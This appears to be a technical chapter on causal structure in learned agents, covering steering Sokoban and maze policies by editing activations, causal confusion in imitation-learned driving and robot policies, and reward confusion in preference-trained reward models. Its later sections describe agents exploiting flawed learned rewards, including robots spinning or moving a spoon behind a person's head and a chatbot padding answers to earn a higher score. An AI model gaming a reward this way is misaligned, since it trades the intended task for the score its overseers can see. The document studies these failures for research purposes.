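The decisive experiment by Bush and colleagues uses levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels the agent must walk one of these routes to reach the boxes, and in others it must push a box along one of them to a target. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

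The researchers then edited the activations to make the long option part of the plan. The probe's weights for a value k form a vector wₖ, and adding this vector to a square's activations raises the probe's score for k:

g′ = g + wₖ

The researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added the vector for the right direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent or the box had made that first move. They left the rest of the long route unedited, so the network had to fill it in. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route, so an edit that merely disrupted the network would not count.

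As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size. There were 200 levels of each kind, made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection, and five trained and five random probes. The average success rates, in per cent, were:

| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
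| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The box result in layer 3 is better evidence than the more eye-catching 98.8 per cent. For the agent's path in layer 3, the random vectors average 27.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. With only five vectors, a spread that wide means at least one of them sent the agent the long way in more than two thirds of the levels. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short path can put the agent off it. This would fit the paper's finding that leaving out the "never" vectors reduced success much more for the agent's path than for the box's route.

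Another test had the opposite aim of making the agent play better. In 200 sealed-corridor levels, the agent solved none without waiting. Adding a single arrow that pointed into the corridor, or one that pushed the first box out of the way, let it solve levels it otherwise failed, although the success rate depended heavily on the layer. Damage to the network is unlikely to explain this, because a damaged network shouldn't start solving puzzles.

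### Edits on harder levels

Those levels were handmade and fairly easy. Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on a standard set of hard levels and used a more precise edit. For activations h and a probe vector p, it makes the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

If the score is already above α, nothing changes. The edit also sets the scores for the other directions to zero.

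Edits to a box's direction worked in 49.3 per cent of attempts on average. Many of the failed edits would have made the agent push a box somewhere it would get stuck, so the researchers also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box. That figure was 82.5 per cent. For edits to the agent's own direction, the two figures were only 7.1 and 20.7 per cent. The plan for the boxes therefore drives behaviour on hard levels too, but the edits no longer gave near-perfect control over the agent's path. When the edits stopped, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

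A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains part of the difference. Instead of using probes, the researchers examined the network's 96 channels one by one. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all squares, so it forms a map of the board. They could read planned paths directly from 59 of the channels. For example, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will go right from there.

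Editing the box channels changed the agent's action in 86.3 per cent of cases, slightly more than the 82.5 per cent for the probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2 per cent for the channels and 20.7 per cent for the probe. The channels for the agent's path matter only when it is not pushing a box, but the test also included moves when it was. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. That is fair for the agent probe, but it seems too harsh for the box probe, whose result was within four points of the channels'.

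They also erased what each channel carried over from earlier steps. Erasing this from the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing it from a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

The weights between channels show how the plan grows. Some weights extend a path one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Others make competing directions on the same square suppress each other until only one stays active. When the researchers removed the weights between two competing directions, both paths stayed active. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

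It is less clear whether this amounts to search. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the network does not compare several plans by their predicted value, since they found no record of such values. The 2025 paper does describe competing paths and treats their activations as something like values, but these activations don't encode a path's length. The network tends to select the shorter path because that path connects the box and target sooner.

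### Patching in activations from another run

The Sokoban edits add vectors that researchers calculated, whereas activation patching replaces activations with values from another run of the same network. An invented network with three internal units shows how patching works. The network decides which way to turn for a piece of cheese. Units a, b and c are each 1 if the cheese is on the right and 0 if it is on the left. The network computes 2 × max(a, b) − 1 and turns right if the result is positive. A probe could read the cheese's position perfectly from any of the three units, including c, which feeds into nothing.

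1. Run the network with the cheese on the right and store the activations, a = b = c = 1.
2. Run it with the cheese on the left. All three are 0, the result is −1 and the network turns left.
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite a with the stored 1 and let the network compute everything after it as usual. The result is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, and the network turns right.
4. Do the same for the other units. Patching b also turns the network right. Patching c leaves the result at −1, which exposes c as idle.

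The experiment can also run the other way, with values from a cheese-left run patched into a cheese-right run:

| Units patched | Turn with the cheese on the left | Turn with the cheese on the right |
|---|---|---|
| none | left | right |
| a | right | right |
| b | right | right |
| a and b | right | left |
| c | left | right |

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) patched a real cheese-seeking agent. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with the cheese always near the top-right corner, and it sometimes goes to the corner instead of the cheese. Its network has 128 channels about halfway through, with 32,768 activations in total. Eleven of these channels appeared to track the cheese.

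In 200 mazes, the researchers replaced the eleven channels with values from a different maze. The network's preferred action at a fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in that maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. A new cheese position often calls for the same turn, so the 40 per cent is not a success rate. The 11 per cent shows that the channels also carry some information about things other than the cheese's position.

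In an even simpler edit, Mini and colleagues set one activation in one channel to +5.5 by hand, and the agent often headed for the matching location in the maze. The agent was harder to redirect the farther that location was from the route to the top-right corner.

### What patching can get wrong

Patching a alone in the invented network produces a = 1 and b = 0, a combination that never occurs in normal running. A real network's reaction to such a state may reveal little about how it usually works. Using values from real runs helps, but even these can be inconsistent with the network's other activations. Bush and colleagues varied the strength of their edits and found that success fell when it was too high. They attribute this to activations unlike any the network normally produces. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased a channel's memory, they let the network recompute the channel's value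 from its other inputs, so that the value would stay closer to those the network had met in training.

Backup routes cause a different error. In the right-hand column of the table, patching either a or b changes nothing, because the other unit still signals that the cheese is on the right. Someone who tested them one at a time in that direction would conclude that neither matters. Patching groups of units and testing in both directions would catch this, but a large network has too many groups to try them all. Mini and colleagues looked for missing routes by comparing their edits with moving the cheese itself. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score for how readily the agent would go to a chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

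A successful set of patches can fit more than one causal explanation. Researchers often test whether a small causal model is a causal abstraction of a network by matching each variable in the model to a group of activations. The model passes if setting a variable always has the same result as setting the matching activations. Suppose one model of the invented network has a single variable for the cheese's side, matched to a and b together, and another has two separate detectors, either of which is enough on its own. Both models pass every test that patches a and b together, so researchers have to patch them separately to tell the models apart.

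Researchers can also study the weights, as Taufeeque and colleagues did in their 2025 Sokoban paper. An account based on weights covers every input and can be used to make new predictions, such as what should happen on a 40-by-40 board, but it takes far more work. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account as partial, and 21 of the 96 channels remained unlabeled.

### Must a capable agent have a model of its environment?

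Two theorems start from the other end and infer what an agent must have learned from how well it performs. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision, with a reward that depends on the decision and on variables in the environment. They assume that:

- the decision does not affect the variables that determine the reward;
- some changes in the environment call for a different decision;
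- the agent knows which intervention has taken place, and chooses well after any intervention that sets or shifts variables without reference to the others, and after any random mixture of these.

If the agent always chooses perfectly, its choices are enough to recover the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects the reward, except in a negligible set of finely tuned environments. If its choices are slightly worse than perfect, the recovered model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to how far the choices fall short.

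The proof finds the probability at which the agent's answer changes. In an invented example, an agent earns 1 for saying correctly whether a lawn is wet. With the sprinkler on, the lawn is wet with probability p = 0.8, which the experimenter does not know. She tells the agent that someone has switched the sprinkler on and then, with probability 1 − q, dried the lawn. The lawn is wet with probability pq, so the agent should say "wet" once pq exceeds 0.5. She raises q and sees the answer change at 0.625, which gives p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. She then repeats the test with the sprinkler off, wetting the lawn instead of drying it if the agent usually answers "dry". If the probability of a wet lawn differs between the two tests, the sprinkler affects the lawn.

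The 2025 paper *General agents contain world models* gives an algorithm that reconstructs an environment from an agent's policy by varying the agent's goals instead of the environment. The paper assumes that the environment is finite and has fixed probabilities, and that the agent observes all of it and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent achieves every goal of up to n steps with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

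Here the proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30 per cent of attempts, and a robot has to try it ten times. It can start by turning left, and then succeeds if the door opens at most k times, or start by turning right, and then succeeds if the door opens more than k times. For k = 2 a perfect robot turns right, because "more than 2" has a probability of 0.62. For k = 3 it turns left, because "at most 3" has a probability of 0.65. The switch puts the door's probability near 3 in 10, and more attempts would narrow it down. In general, if P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the recovered one,

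|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. The paper also proves that an agent pursuing only immediate results need not have learned any of these probabilities.

Neither theorem covers the Sokoban agent. Its moves change the board that determines its reward, which breaks the first assumption of Richens and Everitt. A box stuck in a corner breaks the assumption that every state is reachable from every other. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that in 2025 Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the 2024 result to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. It adds that in all these results the agent receives an explicit label for its task or environment. An agent that sees only its own history would have to hold that information in memory.

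Where the theorems apply, they establish that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not where that information is or whether the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table with the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the 2025 theorem without any planning. Conversely, *General agents contain world models* notes that an agent may have learned a good model but plan badly with it, in which case a probe might find what the algorithm misses.

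The same paper objects to using edits as proof that a network has a world model. Such tests rely on the agent behaving sensibly after an intervention, and by the 2024 theorem an agent that does so across enough interventions must already have a causal model, so the argument may be circular. This doesn't undermine the narrower finding that particular activations steer a box along a particular route. In the Sokoban network, the weights that extend a path also encode which square a push leads to, and negative values stop paths from running into walls. Taufeeque and colleagues regard this as part of a learned model of the game.

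## A driving policy that mistakes the brake light for a reason to brake

The maze and Sokoban agents learned from rewards. Nobody has a good formula for scoring a driver, but recordings of people driving are easy to get, and imitation learning trains an agent on them. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict what an expert did from what the expert saw, then takes the action it predicts.

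A model can learn to predict an expert's actions from anything that accompanies them, including their effects. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine two cars driven by identical networks trained on the same drives. Model A's input shows the windscreen and the dashboard, and model B's input is the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only model B drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and model A has learned to brake only when the light is on. The paper calls this causal misidentification, and most later work calls it causal confusion. A learned reward can go wrong in the same way.

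### The graph over two time steps

Let H be 1 when a pedestrian is in the road, B be 1 when the driver brakes and L be 1 when the light is on. The causal graph for two successive video frames has these arrows:

- Hₜ₋₁ → Bₜ₋₁ and Hₜ → Bₜ, because the driver brakes for pedestrians.
- Hₜ₋₁ → Hₜ, because a pedestrian takes more than one frame to cross.
- Bₜ₋₁ → Lₜ, because braking in one frame turns the light on in the next.

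No arrow runs from Lₜ to Bₜ, but the two still vary together because of the back-door path Lₜ ← Bₜ₋₁ ← Hₜ₋₁ → Hₜ → Bₜ. In general, the previous state and action both influence what the agent sees now, and the present state guides the expert's present action. The past therefore confounds the relationship between the expert's action and any present variable that the expert ignores.

Suppose a recording has 10,000 frames, in which 100 pedestrians each spend 20 frames in the road, and the driver brakes in all 2,000 of those frames. A policy that brakes whenever the brake light is on is wrong only in the first frame of each crossing and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver in 98 per cent of frames. When this policy drives the car, the light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes for a pedestrian and the light never comes on.

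Holding Hₜ fixed blocks the back-door path, so a network that recognised every pedestrian would gain nothing from the light. But pedestrians vary in shape and position, while the light is always in the same place. A network that recognises pedestrians imperfectly can improve its predictions by also using the light.

Testing the policy on recordings kept out of training would not reveal the fault, because the light accompanies braking in those too. Wiring the light to stay on would reveal it, because the human driver would carry on normally while the policy would brake. De Haan and colleagues prove that a policy that matches the expert under every such intervention must rely on the same inputs as the expert. The proof assumes that the causal graph reflects any independence between two variables.

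### Better predictions and worse driving

To reproduce the fault, de Haan and colleagues gave policies their own previous action as an extra input in five standard tasks: MountainCar (driving an underpowered car up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, they printed a symbol for the previous action on the screen. The policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the policies without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy with the symbol had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but earned a lower reward.

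They also point to an experiment by Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where one driving policy saw the car's recent path and another did not:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

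Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts. (It can't be below 1 for a choice among separate actions, so these figures may be logarithms.) The policy with history predicted better but drove little more than half as far and collided nearly twice as often, although the collision counts vary widely.

De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic driving. It is weaker than the evidence from their own experiments, because nobody intervened on the history to test how the policy used it. A car that drifts off course also produces a history unlike any in the recordings, and a policy could react badly to that even if it had learned the right causes.

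### Searching for the right inputs

Statistical tests on the recordings alone cannot reliably identify the right inputs. A standard method keeps an input as a cause if it adds information about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, the two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the action, and the irrelevant previous action shared 0.654. After conditioning on the past, the true causes fell to 0.013 and 0.019, and the irrelevant input scored highest at 0.027. The test would discard the true causes because the game's physics determines the car's present state from its past, so they add almost no new information.

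De Haan and colleagues therefore use interventions. If a state has n variables, the expert might rely on any subset of them, which gives 2ⁿ possible graphs. Training a separate network for each graph would be impractical, so they train one network for all of them. A list G of n zeros and ones specifies which inputs are visible. In each training step, the program picks G at random, sets the hidden inputs to zero and trains the network to predict the expert's action from the visible inputs and G. After training, setting G makes the network act as the policy for that choice of inputs.

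The search then runs policies in the environment:

1. Give each input i a weight wᵢ, initially 0.
2. Pick a G with probability proportional to exp(w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ), so that inputs with high weights are usually visible.
3. Run that policy for one episode and record its total reward.
4. Refit the weights by linear regression on all the episodes so far. An input gets a high weight if episodes in which it was visible earned more.
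5. Repeat, and finally return the most probable G.

The regression saves the program from trying every subset, but it scores each input separately, so it could go wrong if an input's value depends heavily on which others are visible.

When an expert is available, the program can ask the expert questions instead. It runs a mixture of the policies and asks what to do in the states where they disagree most. It then scores each G by how well the policy for that G predicts the expert's answers.

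Running policies worked best. After tens of episodes on MountainCar and Hopper, the search found the correct inputs and came close to the reward of a policy that never saw the previous action. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains an agent until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. Including the previous action as an input made no significant difference to GAIL, presumably because its agent acts in the environment during training and experiences the consequences of its own actions.

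Querying the expert also helped on MountainCar and Hopper, and it took far fewer answers than DAgger, an older method in which the expert labels the states the learner reaches. The queries did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues believe this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward. In Pong, for example, a policy can agree with the expert in most frames and still miss the ball.

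The method also needs inputs that separate the causes from everything else. One pixel of an Atari screen means little alone, so the researchers first trained another network to summarise each Pong screen in 30 numbers. This reduced performance somewhat. To check the result, they replaced the numbers that the search had labelled irrelevant and redrew the screen. The printed symbol changed, but the ball and paddles did not move.

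A direct test on MountainCar used a fixed random rotation to mix the three inputs, so that each one contained part of the previous action. With the inputs mixed, the reward reached by running policies fell from −137 to −145, and the reward reached by querying the expert fell from −140 to −165. The first difference is small, and the paper gives no error bars for it.

Besides recordings, one version of the search needs a reward for each episode, and the other needs an expert on call. Both also try out policies that ignore important inputs. This is harmless in a simulator, but testing on a real car would mean letting it drive with a policy that cannot see pedestrians.

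### A model that treats its own actions as evidence

A related fault occurs when the expert was guided by something that, unlike the brake light, the policy cannot see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes this fault in sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. Language models are the best-known kind.

In a simple example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from records of the choices and results, but not of where the prize was, correctly finds that experts open each box half the time and always win.

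Now the model has to choose. It picks box 1 at random, adds this choice to the sequence as if an expert had made it, and predicts the prize with certainty. The correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The prize's location confounds the expert's choice and the result, but it has no connection with the model's choice, which should therefore count as an intervention:

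P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

where the two terms are for the prize being in box 1 and in box 2. The model may learn from what it finds in the box, but not from having opened it.

The error matters more when actions repeat. In another example there are five slot machines, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Before its first play, the model gives every machine a probability of 0.20 of being the best. The paper's probabilities imply these values for the machine it plays:

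| Probability that the machine is the best | Own play treated as evidence | Own play treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| after playing, before the result | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| after a win | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| after a loss | 0.33 | 0.08 |

A model that treats its own play as evidence rates the machine more highly after losing on it than before playing it. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each method. Two of the three runs that treated plays as evidence settled on the wrong machine, while all three that treated plays as interventions ended up mostly on the best one. Six runs illustrate the mechanism but are too few to measure how often it leads to the wrong machine.

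The remedy during training is to let the model act and then ask the expert what it would have done at that point. The expert's answer is used to correct the model's prediction, while the model's own action goes into the history. DAgger collects labels in a similar way, but to cover unfamiliar states, and a model with enough capacity and data might not need it. More recordings do not help in this case. If the model opens box 1 and the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording does not contain what happens after box 1 is opened, and another recording that begins with box 1 may come from a game with the prize elsewhere. Ortega and colleagues leave learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

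Language models can in principle have the same problem, because their own earlier output becomes part of the input for the next word, alongside the user's text. The paper opens with an invented conversation in which a fast-food chatbot insists that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction to tacos, and then goes back to cheeseburgers, but it does not measure the effect in real models. The effect should be large when the conversation leaves unclear what the writer of such a text would have known, and small otherwise.

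### Causes missing from the recordings

Researchers have since looked for extra assumptions that make imitation from recordings possible. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate hidden causes that the expert could see from those that nobody saw. In their example, a program learns to price airline tickets from past prices. The experts who set the profit margins knew about holidays and other events that the data leave out. Operating costs also moved the final prices, but the experts did not know them when they set the margins. The recorded action is then

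aₜ = π(sₜ, cₜ) + eₜ

where π is the expert's policy, sₜ the recorded state, cₜ the context that only the expert saw and eₜ the noise from costs.

Suppose fuel becomes expensive for a few weeks, so prices rise and bookings fall. Weak bookings then coincide with high prices in the training data, and a cloned policy learns to raise prices when bookings are weak, which no expert intended.

Shao and colleagues remove this error with an instrument, a variable that affects the input but has no connection with the hidden noise. They use the history up to k steps ago, hₜ₋ₖ, on the assumption that noise from that long ago is independent of today's. Bookings from before the fuel price rose help to predict today's bookings, but have nothing to do with today's fuel price. The policy π̂ that they want must satisfy

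E[aₜ − π̂(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

which means that its errors average out to zero for every possible earlier history. Their algorithm first learns to generate the recent history and action from the earlier history, then trains the policy on what it generates. The policy can use the full history to guess at the holidays, though it can't recover everything the expert knew.

The method requires noise that is added to the action, as in the equation, and a rough estimate of how long that noise lasts. A larger k is safer, but it weakens the instrument because older history predicts the present less well. Without such assumptions, the recordings are generally not enough to determine the expert's policy. Researchers face a similar problem when they use hospital records to choose treatments.

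Another approach uses a known causal graph to determine whether a safe set of inputs exists. Bareinboim and colleagues give a complete graphical condition for when cloning can match the expert. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies a criterion of this kind to long tasks with simulated robots. In one task, a four-legged "ant" has to walk through a maze in wind that the policy cannot observe. The expert knows which way the robot faces, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. Both the robot's direction and the wind affect the compass, so using it as an input opens a misleading path between the expert's actions and the outcome. The criterion therefore excludes the compass from the policy's inputs.

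In the medium maze, four standard imitation methods that used the compass never reached the goal once the wind changed. Without the compass, the same methods succeeded in 74.1 to 90.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 87.6 per cent for the expert. Under the original wind, both versions had earned nearly the same return, so ordinary testing would have missed the fault.

Even without the compass, plain cloning reached only 39.8 per cent in the large maze, against 55.9 per cent for the expert, because small errors took the robot to places the demonstrations did not cover. A method that also learned from the robot's own attempts reached 58.9 per cent.

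Tagor and colleagues overstate their results when they say that methods that ignore causes fail catastrophically everywhere. On their hardest task, a humanoid in a large maze, plain cloning with the misleading sensor succeeded 5 per cent of the time and the expert 7 per cent, a gap within the margin of error. The experiments also supply the correct causal graph, whereas an engineer with a real robot would have to know already that the wind disturbs the compass and is likely to change.

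### Driving policies since 2025

Hidden causes also arise when engineers build the expert themselves. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the usual expert is a program that reads the exact position of every car and pedestrian from the simulator. The student has to imitate it using cameras and other sensors. The expert may brake for a pedestrian who is hidden from the student's sensors by a lorry, so the student can only link the braking to something else in the images.

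Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, changed the expert instead of the student. Their expert ignores whatever the student's cameras could not see. It also drives more cautiously where the student would be unsure, for instance at night. They then worked on a shortcut in the student, which steered towards the next point on its route even when another vehicle was in the way. The driving score, from 0 to 100, multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions:

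| Cumulative change | Longest6 v2 (long routes) | Bench2Drive (short routes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert | 22.51 ± 4.42 | 83.56 ± 0.32 |
| New expert | 34.05 ± 1.50 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |
| Route point combined with the scene earlier in the network | 40.70 ± 2.86 | 87.26 ± 0.47 |
| Three route points instead of one | 42.13 ± 0.75 | 89.29 ± 0.45 |

The new expert drove no better than the old one, so the student improved because the demonstrations were easier to learn from. The experiment does not separate the effect of hiding unseen objects from that of driving more cautiously. The shortcut had also been useful, because steering hard for the next point brought the student back to its route. Once Nguyen and colleagues weakened the shortcut, the student left its route more often.

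In more recent driving policies, the car's own speed and motion can cause a problem similar to the brake light. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes planners that rely on these readings instead of the scene outside, and gives the network a separate branch that plans without them. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), a policy can achieve competitive driving results from the car's motion and navigation instructions alone, which counts against the tests as much as the policies.

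Human eye movements may help identify the right inputs without trial runs. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving. They trained networks to respond most strongly to the same parts of the image, and report that the gain over plain cloning was 179 per cent larger than the next best method's on Atari and 76 per cent larger in driving. The method assumes that the expert doesn't look at irrelevant things. The paper acknowledges that this isn't always true, and a driver may well glance at a dashboard light.

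### Robots that need a memory

Many robot policies avoid the problem by using only the current observation, but a robot that has to add two spoons of sugar must keep track of whether it has already added one. Researchers have traditionally worried that a policy with memory will just repeat its last action.

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, tested this by measuring how well each action predicted the next. Older policies, trained by regression, were more predictable than the expert, as feared. Modern diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, were much less predictable than the expert. They made too little use of their past actions. Training them to reproduce past actions as well as future ones roughly tripled the performance of policies with long histories.

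Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, found that this remedy works only on some tasks. In one of their tests, a simulated robot had to press seven buttons in a fixed order, so it had to know how many it had already pressed. They added a training objective that made the network report this number. Its reports became more accurate on unseen expert demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts their accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent, and the success rate fell from 55.5 to 19.0 per cent. The pattern from Pong recurred even though the researchers had told the network exactly which fact to extract.

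Mark and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how few of the possible histories the demonstrations cover. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled demonstrators rarely record mistakes and recoveries. A network can therefore learn to count button presses from a pattern in smooth demonstrations, such as their timing, that disappears when the robot fumbles. They replace the full history with a few key frames, such as the moments when a button goes down, which a separate vision-language model picks out. In tests on real robots, this raised success rates by 70 per cent over the best alternative. Fumbled and smooth attempts now give the policy much the same input, but somebody still has to specify which events matter for each task.

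## What a learned reward model responds to

People often find it easier to compare two attempts at a task than to demonstrate the task or write a formula for scoring it. Engineers therefore collect comparisons, use them to train a reward model (a network that scores behaviour), and train an agent to earn high scores. For chatbots, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

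A reward model can make the same kind of mistake as the driving policy that relied on its brake light. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion. Reward confusion can do more damage than an ordinary prediction error, because training pushes the agent towards behaviour that the model scores too highly.

### Fitting a score to comparisons

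Suppose a rater compares two answers, A and B, to the same question. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns their scores into a probability:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 points gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

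The language model π then learns to write answers y to prompts x that maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL term measures how far the model has moved from its starting version π_ref, and β sets the price of moving.

In this invented set of 1,000 comparisons, each pair has one accurate and one inaccurate answer. Raters care only about accuracy and choose the accurate answer nine times in ten. The accurate answer is usually longer, because people who know the answer have more to write.

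| The accurate answer is | Pairs | Raters prefer the accurate answer | Raters prefer the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the longer one | 900 | 810 | 810 |
| the shorter one | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 820 |

A reward model that identified the accurate answer in every pair would give length no weight. Suppose instead that it identifies the accurate answer in only 80 per cent of pairs, whatever the answers' lengths. With that classification alone, it would predict 74 per cent of the raters' choices. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives 0.67 points to the answer classified as accurate and 1.31 to the longer answer, so the longer answer always scores higher. This fit predicts 82 per cent of the choices.

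A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to pad its answers. More comparisons of the same kind would not change the weights, but adding enough pairs in which the inaccurate answer is longer would reduce the weight on length to zero.

### Robots that earn the wrong reward

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the problem in simulated robots. In Reacher, an arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

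Each task has a known true reward, which the researchers used in place of a human rater. They recorded 324 attempts by a trained robot, with varying amounts of random movement mixed in, and labelled all 52,326 possible pairs by which attempt had earned more reward. They then trained the reward model on these labels without giving it the true reward.

Some of the reward model's inputs had no effect on the true reward. In Reacher, these were the angles and speeds of the joints and the coordinates of the target, because the true reward depended only on the distance between tip and target and on the force of the motors. The irrelevant inputs included the position of the person's head in Feeding and the positions of the shoulder, elbow and wrist in Itch Scratching.

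The researchers then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward, with these results:

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen preferences predicted correctly | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success after training on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success after training on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned reward earned by the first robot | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
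| Learned reward earned by the second robot | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that the fault was in the learned reward. It was higher for the robot that failed, so reinforcement learning had worked as intended. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct but the agent learned a substitute for the coin.

The Reacher robot folded its arm and spun. In the training attempts, joint speed happened to be slightly correlated with high reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The weight did little harm at ordinary speeds, but the spinning arm moved far faster than anything in the training data. Removing the irrelevant inputs and retraining greatly improved Reacher's performance.

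It did not help in the Feeding task, where the model had misused a relevant input. Nearly every recorded spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward a lower signed distance, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. As a result, the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. A correct list of causes would not have prevented this, because the model also has to learn how each cause affects the reward.

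Leaving a cause out of the reward model's input did even more harm. When Tien and colleagues removed information about the food, the success rate fell from 97.3 per cent to 4.0 per cent, though this comparison started from a better reward model than the one in the table. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward, also without information about the food, still succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

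More data raised success on Feeding from 5.7 per cent with 780 comparisons to 60.3 per cent with 52,326, but barely changed it on Itch Scratching. Part of the failure on Feeding was therefore due to a shortage of data. Accuracy on held-out comparisons predicted behaviour poorly. With noisy labels, some reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5 per cent.

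Two obvious remedies also failed. Penalising the robot for straying from the training data made things worse, because the robot learned to exploit the penalty too. In a preliminary test, the robot still performed poorly after 50 rounds of adding comparisons of its latest attempts.

### Which attributes raise a chatbot's score?

An engineer can delete joint speed from a robot's inputs, but nobody can delete length from an answer. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measure its effect on the score instead. A naive comparison subtracts the average score of short answers from that of long ones, and so includes everything else that differs between them. The quantity they want is

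E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

where y(1) and y(0) are the same answer to prompt x with and without the attribute.

A language model can produce the missing version if it receives an instruction to make the answer longer and change nothing else. But it also corrects spelling and tidies the layout. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite twice:

1. Take a short answer and have the model lengthen it.
2. Have the model shorten the result again.
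3. Subtract the score of the second rewrite from the score of the first.

The order is reversed for an answer that starts out long. Both texts in the subtraction have now been through the rewriter, so both have corrected spelling.

One example is a short, carelessly typed answer about video games, which scored 0.117. A longer rewrite scored 0.155, and shortening that rewrite brought the score to 0.147. This leaves 0.007 of the initial 0.038 increase for length, since the other 0.031 remained after the text was shortened. Using only the first rewrite would attribute the full 0.038 to length.

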